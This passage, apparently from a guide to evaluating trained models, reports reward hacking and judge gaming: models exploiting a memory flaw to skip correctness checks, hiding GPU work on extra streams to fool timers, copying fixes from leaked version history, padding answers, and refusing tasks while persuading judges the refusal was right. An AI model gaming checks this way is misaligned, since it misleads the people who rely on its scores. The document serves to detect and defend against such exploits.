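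In a small open experiment in 2026, such a score rose while accuracy fell. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with eight answers to each. The prompt asked for the final answer between two tags, and one run rewarded only the tags. On 50 evaluation problems, the share of answers with tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps. By then nearly every answer earned the full reward, which left almost no learning signal.

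A format-only control run can therefore harm a model, so a team that uses one should compare it with both the untrained model and the trained one. A second run gave the correct answer 70% of the weight and the tags 30%. Tag use rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%.

The experiment also compared three rules for finding the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the final answer in each of 500 responses, and 140 of those answers were right. The first two columns of numbers count each rule's mistakes on those responses. The last two give the results of training once with each rule as the reward.

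| Rule | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Correct out of 50, most likely words | Accuracy, randomly sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number appears anywhere | 57 | 5 | 23 | 34.3% |
| Last number is correct | 5 | 12 | 16 | 32.5% |
| Number between the tags is correct | 2 | 96 | 24 | 28.2% |
| Untrained model | – | – | 23 | 26.5% |

The last-number rule was the most accurate measure, but it was the worst reward on the 50 test questions, where the model trained with it got seven fewer right than the untrained model. That gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the ranking depended on how the model chose its words. When the model sampled them at random, as it did in training, the last-number rule ranked second, and the model trained with it beat the untrained model by six points. This is a reason to test how well a grader works as a reward separately from how accurately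 it measures, but it isn't evidence that accurate graders make bad rewards.

During training with the tag rule, the model's score under that rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, so a team using the rule for both training and testing would report that accuracy had nearly tripled. But accuracy under the last-number rule rose by less than two points. Tag use rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, while the share of tagged answers that were right rose only from about 24% to 30%. The tag rule gave almost no credit for wrong answers, but it still produced a false gain because the untrained model had been losing marks for missing tags.

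### Unit tests and what maintainers would accept

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. It misses inputs that its author overlooked, and it does not check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or breaks something elsewhere.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so an agent scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

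After this adjustment, the agents scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some only for style, but others failed to fix the issue or broke other code.

The agents were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. An earlier, much smaller METR comparison used 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were also harder, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later sample, so the two studies can't be combined.

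The five agents in the later study were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All date from 2024 or 2025, and METR cautions that newer models might perform differently.

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores would distort a reported gain only if it grew from one model to the next. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. With only the leading models included, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study gives strong evidence that tests miss a lot, but weak evidence that this inflates progress. It did not train any model against the tests, and such training would directly reward a model for finding what they miss.

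*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and found that the task files still contained the project's version history, which can include the fix that a task asks for. More tests of the same kind would not have caught the problem, since a copied fix passes them all.

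Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects often check for one specific change rather than accept any valid solution. A policy can then raise its score by learning the expected function names, much as the small mathematics model did by learning the tags.

### Timing and the AI CUDA Engineer

Speed seems an even safer reward, because timing a program requires no judgment. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote faster kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models proposed versions of a kernel and an evaluation program compared each one's output with that of PyTorch, a standard AI library. The program timed the correct versions, and the models saw some of them as examples in the next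 round. No model's weights changed, but the search favored whatever the evaluation program rewarded.

The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues listed a speedup of 381 times. The median speedup across all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

Outsiders soon failed to reproduce the claimed speeds, and a Twitter user found the reason. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said that this had happened "in a number of cases", admitted to other exploits and apologized. The company already knew that its search could exploit the evaluation, because it had thrown out some early results that reused the output of an earlier PyTorch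 run.

According to the corrected report, the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases" and the company has made the evaluation code more robust. The report still lists speedups of at least 50 times for some operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, explains that figure. Lange, Sun and colleagues reran an improved system on 200 of the tasks. When they removed the tasks with design flaws, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. In the diagonal-matrix task, the PyTorch code performs a full matrix multiplication, although it only needs to multiply each row by one number. A kernel that just multiplies the rows is 51 times faster, which is a real gain over a poor baseline.

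Another task ends with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the result is always 1. A kernel that simply returned 1 was 124 times faster than PyTorch, and no test of its output could have caught it, because the output was correct. Other tasks produced only values between −0.01 and 0.01. If a grader tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns all zeros passes these tasks.

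### The same problems under reinforcement learning

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with measured speed as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped while the calculation was still running. The reported 18-fold speedup was entirely artificial.

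After dealing with this exploit, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times across 250 tasks. A few extreme results can distort the average, since a single kernel that is 120 times faster raises it by almost 0.5. One of their showcase results is a 64-fold speedup on the same diagonal-matrix task that Lange, Sun and colleagues excluded. The median is a better guide to what training achieved on a typical task.

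Models can write fast kernels without cheating. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team whose coding agents wrote every line of its contest entries. The team won a first, a second and a third place among 245 submissions. This is better evidence than a speedup on a team's own timer, because the organizers decided how to measure the kernels.

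### Checks for a grader written as code

The first check should happen before training. For its kernel benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA ran an AI agent against every candidate task and dropped the tasks that the agent could exploit. The contract team can run a similar check in an afternoon by asking a strong model to write wrong answers that the team's matching program will pass.

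Someone who did not write the training grader should write the final tests, and the policy should never receive a score from them. The tests should use many inputs, because a kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five random tests, the number used in earlier work, but almost no chance of passing the 1,000 that Li and colleagues used. The inputs should also vary in kind, since some of the kernels in Sakana's follow-up lost their speed on input sizes that the search had not used. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) combines a hidden test suite, which draws inputs from four distributions, with a stronger baseline.

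A text-matching grader can be checked with a second program that finds the answer by a different rule. Suppose the grader used in the contract team's training counts 12 of 25 facts, such as notice periods, as correct before training and 19 after. A colleague writes another program from the questions alone, and it counts 15 and 17 on the same responses. The gain is seven by the first program and two by the second, so the team should read the responses on which the programs disagree.

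The grading code also needs to be protected from the policy. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the generated code can't modify. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each submission in its own process and supplies fresh inputs at new memory addresses, so a kernel can't store a result and return it later. It also bans extra streams and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such defenses in its specification, so they apply from the start and not only when a result looks suspicious. A team with ordinary programming tasks should at least delete the version history, keep the expected outputs on another machine and restore the original test files before the final run.

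Physical limits provide an alarm that does not depend on knowing the trick. *SOL-ExecBench* estimates the shortest possible running time from the hardware:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations needed}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes to move}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

For one task the estimated minimum time is 0.06 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.02 milliseconds would trigger an inspection. It would not prove cheating, because the estimate uses only the size of the data, and a kernel may use a legitimate shortcut when the data has a special structure.

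Some exploits can be found only by reading the code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six that appeared during reinforcement learning. In one, the policy called the standard operation it was supposed to replace, and in another it defined a new kernel but never ran it. The output is correct in both cases. Reviewers should start with the largest gains, which contribute most to an average and are the most likely to be false. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this when it reused Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct and, if that kernel gamed the test, rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

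Every gain on a pass-or-fail test is the same size, so the contract team can't pick out the largest ones to read. It should read all 15 questions that went from wrong to right, along with the base model's passing answers on the six questions that got worse, which are few enough for a lawyer to read in full.

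## Choosing and checking an independent grader

An independent grader, as defined earlier, took no part in training or in choosing the final model. It could be anything from a model closely related to the training grader to a practicing lawyer. The choice matters because a second grader can expose only the mistakes it doesn't share with the training grader.

### Degrees of independence

| Grader for the final test | Example for contract review | Mistakes it may share with the training grader |
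|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | The training grader, told to be stricter | Most of them, because its knowledge of law and its taste in writing are the same |
| Same family | A larger model from the same developer | Gaps and preferences that come from similar training |
| Another family | Another developer's model | Weaknesses common to language models, such as trusting confident text |
| Another criterion | A program that checks whether each quoted clause is in the contract | Few, but it covers only part of what makes an answer good |
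| Human experts | Lawyers who don't know which version wrote each answer | Being impressed by fluent writing |
| Real-world outcome | The share of answers that clients' lawyers use without correction | Few, but results come slowly and depend on much besides the model |

The rows aren't strictly ranked, because a team can combine a new criterion with any kind of grader, and a simple search for quoted clauses may catch an invented one that several strong models miss.

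A grader can agree closely with reference labels even when it isn't independent of their source. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, discloses that all its agents and judges came from one developer's model family. In one test, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39. A judge that agrees with the model's labels may be right, or both models may be making the same mistake.

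### Judges that favor their relatives

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own author}$$

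A model that ranks its own answer third when the other judges rank it fifth on average has a bias of two places. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric. It shrank by only about 0.09 places when they could see which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names does not remove the bias. The average was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

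Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased simply for writing good answers, but the measure can't show which judge is right. A model that has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together will write that in its answer and later mark the answer as accurate, even if it doesn't favor its own style. A team choosing a grader should avoid both stylistic bias and shared false beliefs, since either one leads a judge to overlook its own kind of error.

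The preference extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open-weight models, with no judge marking its own answers. On a simple measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers instead gave a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 and 8.4 points for the other two families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found a modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were.

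Familiarity may explain much of this. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a judge typically gave each word or word piece about twice the probability in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

If a judge's preference for its own model family raises the contract model's scores equally before and after training, the measured gain stays the same. The preference does distort a comparison with a rival company's model. It could also distort the gain if training against a grader makes the contract model write more like that grader's family, because a second judge from that family may then score the new answers higher for their similar style.

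The order of the answers can matter even more than model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Averaging the two orders removes the position advantage but turns each of those cases into a tie, so more than half of the comparisons no longer help separate the models.

Before correcting a grader for a known bias, such as favoring long answers, a team needs human grades to find out which way the grader errs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on machine-written summaries that people had rated for quality. The longer summaries were better on the whole, so the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones.

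### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they all make mistakes on the same answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on tasks about how sentences relate to each other. Nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

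$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.5. Three judges, the size of the reference panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used, would be worth 1.7. Errors in contract review may be more or less correlated than in these tasks, but a team shouldn't assume that judges from different developers are independent. Giving some judges more weight than others can't create information that the panel lacks.

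Giving the grader reference answers can help when switching to another judge doesn't. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that human-written reference answers made even strong judges more accurate. A lawyer could therefore write a reference answer to each of the 60 questions before anyone sees the test results. The team would still need to check the grader's verdicts, because GPT-4o had the correct answers in Su's experiment and still passed dozens of responses that did not contain them.

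### Deceptive answers that two judges rewarded

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between judges can be badly misleading. The researchers followed the design of the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores.

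Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning to predict its scores.

Judges with and without reasoning both agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A team choosing by these scores would have picked the larger judge.

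The researchers then used the judges to train three small policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge.

| Training judge | Its own score for the policies | The gold judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Rose to the maximum for most policies | Rose at first, then fell sharply |
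| With reasoning | Rose almost to the maximum | Kept rising, and sped up after 700 to 1,000 steps |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it, although the rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7.

The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused to do the task, then added text meant to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but it still failed to detect the deception.

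The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares answers side by side. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, meaning that GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the baseline model's about nine times out of ten. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. On a set of hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, also by giving deceptive answers.

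Liu and colleagues did not test whether this would also have fooled a judge from another model family, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models. The benchmark also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but they chose GPT-4.1 because its results were more stable. The choice of policy also mattered, as policies based on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

Training the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may have copied its weaknesses, so that a trick learned against them also worked on the gold judge. One comparison suggests this explanation. Some reasoning judges were trained to predict scores without first imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version still agreed with the gold judge almost as well, at 85.1, but the policies trained with these judges scored poorly with the gold judge, as did those trained with non-reasoning judges.

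Answers can therefore be poor even when two or three model judges rate them highly. A person who asked for a short story and got a refusal would have noticed at once, so the contract team should read a sample of answers even if scores from every model judge improve.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

If a lawyer measures how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, the team can estimate the true score from the reported one. Let $t$ be the share of answers that are right, $p$ the share of right answers that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

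$$\text{observed pass rate} = t\,p + (1-t)\,f, \qquad t = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - f}{p - f}$$

Suppose the grader passes 90% of the base model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The observed 55% then means a true score of (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 56%. After training, the observed score is 70%. If the grader still passes 90% of right answers, the true score depends on how many wrong ones it now passes:

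| Wrong answers passed after training | True score after training | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 19 points |
| 30% | 67% | 10 points |
| 45% | 56% | None |

In the 10% row, the grader's error rates haven't changed, and the true gain is larger than the reported 15 points. Constant error rates shrink the reported gain, here to 80% of its true size, because some improvements go unrecorded. In the other two rows, the reported gain is too large because the error rate has changed. So the team has to measure the rates again on the trained model's answers rather than rely on a check made before training.

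*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for judge bias, the average amount by which a judge's score exceeds the true one. The paper stresses that bias can vary widely between models, so a team must estimate it separately for each. In the 45% row, the bias goes from −1 point before training to +14 points after.

They also prove that high agreement does not rule out a large bias. If a grader agrees with a lawyer on a share $r$ of answers, its score can be too high or too low by as much as $1 - r$. Suppose the contract grader agrees with the lawyer on 92.5% of answers from each version. It could score the base model 7.5 points too low and the trained model 7.5 points too high, showing a 15-point gain when the model had not improved.

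A weak judge can make an improved model look worse. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the model already gets right everything that the judge gets right. Any further question the model learns to answer correctly must be one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks the improvement as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge ranks better models lower. They illustrate a similar reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with GPT-4 as the judge and artificially improved copies of a Claude model as the models being tested.

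The correction requires many human grades because the error rates are uncertain too. If a lawyer finds 20 wrong answers from the trained model and the grader passed 9 of them, the grader's error rate on wrong answers is 45%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66%. With those limits, the formula gives true scores of 69% and 17%, a range too wide to be useful even before adding the uncertainty in the other two figures.

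*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the two pass rates in the estimation and lets them differ between kinds of output. This would suit a contract grader that is reliable on notice periods but often passes wrong answers about liability. However, each additional rate needs human grades to support it, and a 60-question test provides few of them.

### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

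Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a large set of machine grades without trusting them. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the team uses the average difference between human and machine grades in that sample to correct the machine's overall score:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average machine grade} + \text{average of (human grade} - \text{machine grade)}$$

Suppose the team has a much larger test of 1,000 questions, and its grader passes 70% of the trained model's answers. A lawyer grades a random 50 of those answers. The grader passed 35 of the 50, and the lawyer passed 28. The correction is −7/50, or −14 points, so the estimated pass rate is 56%.

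The method works even if nobody knows why the grader errs, but it needs a random sample, because a lawyer who reads only the suspicious answers will overestimate the error rate. It also needs separate samples for developing and testing the grader. If the team rewrites the grading prompt until the grader matches the lawyer on those 50 answers, the correction will be too small for the other 950.

The machine grades add less precision than their number suggests. In this example, suppose the grader passed nine answers that the lawyer failed and failed two that the lawyer passed. The lawyer's 50 grades alone have a standard error of 7.0 points. Adding the 950 other machine grades, with the best possible weight on them, reduces it to 5.9. Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human grades:

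$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers people graded, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine grades. In this example, $\rho^2$ is 0.32, so 50 human grades are equivalent to about 72.

Arawjo built the correction into evalstats, a free Python package, and tested it in simulations. Arawjo suggests that machine grades are worth adding if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 but not if it is below 0.2. The package requires at least 15 human grades for each model version, and Arawjo advises 30. For a before-and-after comparison, people should grade both versions' answers to the same questions.

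The correction is needed even when agreement looks good. In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests produced the most false findings when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. A grader can rank answers much as people do and still score one of the two groups being compared slightly too high.

Arawjo also demonstrated the problem using 860 real essays by students learning English. Trained raters found no significant difference in quality between four essay topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six models from six developers agreed with the raters fairly well, scoring 0.66 where 1 is perfect agreement. But on a five-point scale, the panel graded one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low, so tests on its raw scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction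 with 30 human grades per topic, the test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, 3.7% of them still produced a false finding, the same rate as using the human grades alone.

Grading bias can also hide an improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made feedback better but shorter, and the judge was biased toward long answers. The judge's scores barely changed (−0.08 points out of 25), while the corrected gain was 1.43 points.

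### The limit on what machine grades can save

Dorner and colleagues proved how much any unbiased correction of this kind can save. For pass-or-fail grades, the effective number of human grades can't rise by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many machine grades the team collects. They then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most one-half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model is right, provided that it agrees at least half the time. In that case the factor is at most two. A team that would have needed 400 human grades still needs at least 200.

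The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the factor can reach four, though in practice it is often much lower. In the 1,000-question example, the grader disagrees with the lawyer on 22% of answers and the model gets 44% wrong, so the limit is four, but the actual correlation keeps the factor below 1.5.

Experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, are consistent with this. With pass-or-fail grades, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Having the judge output a probability instead increased the possible saving slightly.

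The proof assumes that people grade a random sample and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The second assumption fails for some tasks. A lawyer may need an hour to find every clause that limits liability in a long contract, but only a minute to confirm that a quoted clause does so. A good grader can save much more human work on tasks like that.

Machine grades would save lawyers little work on the contract team's original test. If lawyers graded 30 of the 60 answers from each version and $\rho^2$ were 0.4, adding the machine grades would make the estimate as precise as one from 37.5 lawyer-graded answers. If lawyers graded the other 30 too, the estimate would have the precision of 60.

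### Grading all 120 answers blind

Two versions of a model produce only 120 answers on a 60-question test. At five minutes each, a lawyer can grade them all in ten hours, which would cost $5,000 at the $500 an hour used earlier. Having a lawyer grade every answer removes the need for any correction formula, which is an advantage of small tests over large ones.

The lawyer shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. A colleague removes the labels, converts the answers to plain text, shuffles all 120 and leaves out the training grader's verdicts. Habits such as listing every clause may still reveal the trained model, so after grading each answer, the lawyer can guess which version wrote it. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has partly failed, and the report should mention it.

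If several lawyers share the grading, the same lawyer should grade both answers to a question. One lawyer may be much stricter than another, and this keeps most of that difference from affecting the measured gain.

The lawyers also need a question broader than the training rubric, such as "Could you send this answer to a client without correcting it?" With that question, they could catch an invented penalty even if no criterion mentions it. They can then mark the same answers against the rubric to show whether the grader misapplied its criteria or the criteria left something out.

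Human grading does not rule out chance as the cause of a gain. Suppose the lawyers pass 31 answers before training and 36 after, with 13 questions improving and 8 getting worse. The gain is now five questions, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.38. The lawyers have removed the credit the training grader gave to wrong answers, but the benchmark still has too few questions to show whether the model improved.

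### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about whether an answer is good. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. Awuni and colleagues asked three language researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, and excluded one researcher under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on which answer was better, or that the two were tied, for 66.5% of the pairs.

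Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two language researchers had a kappa of 0.48. For the contract test, suppose two lawyers grade the 120 answers, agree on 102 of them (85%), and each pass 60% of the 120. They would agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so kappa is 0.69.

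The two lawyers agree with each other 85% of the time, so an automatic grader that matches one of them 85% of the time does as well as the other lawyer, and 95% would be too much to expect. But two graders with the same rate of disagreement can affect the measured gain very differently. If the lawyers' disagreements are spread evenly over both versions of the model, they add noise to the gain without favoring either version, whereas an automatic grader's disagreements may all be extra passes for the trained model, which would inflate the gain.

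The team should therefore report the gain according to each lawyer as well as the combined result. If one lawyer finds a gain of seven questions and the other finds a gain of one, they should discuss the answers they graded differently, still without knowing which version wrote each. They may find that one of them accepts answers that omit the notice period and the other doesn't. In that case the standard needs rewriting, and both lawyers should regrade all 120 answers using the new one.

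### Using experts during training

Experts can also help keep the training grader close to their own judgment. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for a policy that rewrites users' questions before a search. Their experiments used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, then checked that a model using the rubric ranked good rewrites above bad ones, as the experts had. That check can catch a bad rubric before training. It gives little evidence about the rewrites that the policy produces after training, so a team would need to repeat it on those.

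Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, collected new feedback throughout training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. A grader built from the same model as the policy supplied the rewards. At intervals, a stronger Claude model, standing in for a human expert, graded the policy's latest answers with written comments, and the researchers updated the grader to match this feedback.

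They also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to see how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. The table shows how much of that improvement was achieved by the methods that needed fewer expert grades.

| Training grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap grader with a rubric updated from expert comments | Up to 35% | About 35% |
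| Cheap grader fine-tuned on expert comments and scores | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Even training with the grader that was never updated relied on the expert, because the researchers used the expert's scores to decide when to stop. Updating the rubric helped little after the first round. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, but it required the expert's written comments. When a cheap grader was trained only on the expert's numbers, its scores stopped matching the expert's within 200 steps of every update.

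In general, agreement between the cheap grader and the expert fell as training went on, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit.

The savings are large, but the method would still be expensive if people did the grading. The smallest fine-tuning runs started with 3,000 expert grades and added 1,500 at each update. At five minutes per grade, a lawyer would need 250 hours for the first 3,000, which would cost $125,000. A model acting as the expert is more consistent than a group of real lawyers. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

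The expert that guided training also measured the results, so it was no longer independent by the definition used here. If the final policy had learned to exploit the expert's weaknesses, these scores would not have shown this.

### What an outside evaluator adds

An outside evaluator can write questions the team has never seen, choose a setup that does not favor the team's model, and hire graders with no stake in the result. In one example of independent grading, METR had software maintainers review patches blind.

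An evaluator that reruns the team's 60 questions with the team's grader can catch a reporting error or an unusually lucky run, but not grader overfitting. To detect overfitting, the evaluator needs its own standard of a good answer and people who can apply it.

A team can still select favorable results when an independent evaluator does the scoring. If the team submits ten checkpoints and publishes the best score, that score is inflated just as it would be on an internal test. If the team can keep a bad result private, readers will see only the good ones. The team and the evaluator should agree beforehand on one trained model, one baseline and a date for publishing both scores, whatever they are.

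The evaluator should also keep its questions and rubrics secret after the test, so that it can use them again on the next version.

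## Two published results assessed step by step

Readers of a published result rarely have the team's records, so they can check only what the report contains. Two reports from 2025 contain enough information to try every check in order. One is an OpenAI tutorial that tests a model on 100 medical questions. The other is a research paper, mostly from Meta, with 685 test questions in its main field and a blind study by experts.

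### OpenAI's three medical graders

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a tutorial for developers on using the company's training service. OpenAI did not offer its result as a scientific claim. It is a good test case because it includes the code, the grading prompts and the scores.

OpenAI took the questions from a public set of medical problems, kept the 9,169 that begin with a patient's age, and drew 100 at random for training and another 100 for testing. Each question has a short reference answer, such as "aspirin", and OpenAI prompted the model, o4-mini, to reply with exactly one phrase.

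OpenAI first graded answers with a program that compared text, with word overlap with the reference counting for 85% of the score and an exact match for 15%. The reward stayed flat during training, so OpenAI switched to Model Grader 1, its name for GPT-4.1 with a rubric. The rubric gave points for an exact match, a clinical synonym, a disease in the same family and a shared word. It had no penalty for extra text, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points.

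The policy soon exploited this. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points while the policy added synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans to its answers. When the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, it specified a chewable 325 mg dose and added nitroglycerin.

Model Grader 2 sorts each answer into one of six levels, from the same concept (1.00) through the wrong subtype of a disease (0.45) to unrelated (0). The level supplies 90% of the score and spelling similarity the other 10%. An answer loses 0.05 if it omits an important adjective such as "acute". One of the prompt's seven worked examples leaves out this deduction, giving "pancreatitis" 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", although the formula gives 0.793.

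The new grader can still give a padded answer a high score. One of the trained model's answers was "acute rheumatic fever due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis mediated by type ii hypersensitivity", when the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever". If the grader treats the two as the same concept, the formula gives the long answer 0.92. OpenAI acknowledges that some wordiness remained.

### The final scores and the baseline

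OpenAI ran each model three times on the 100 test questions and scored the answers with Model Grader 2, which also supplied the reward during training.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
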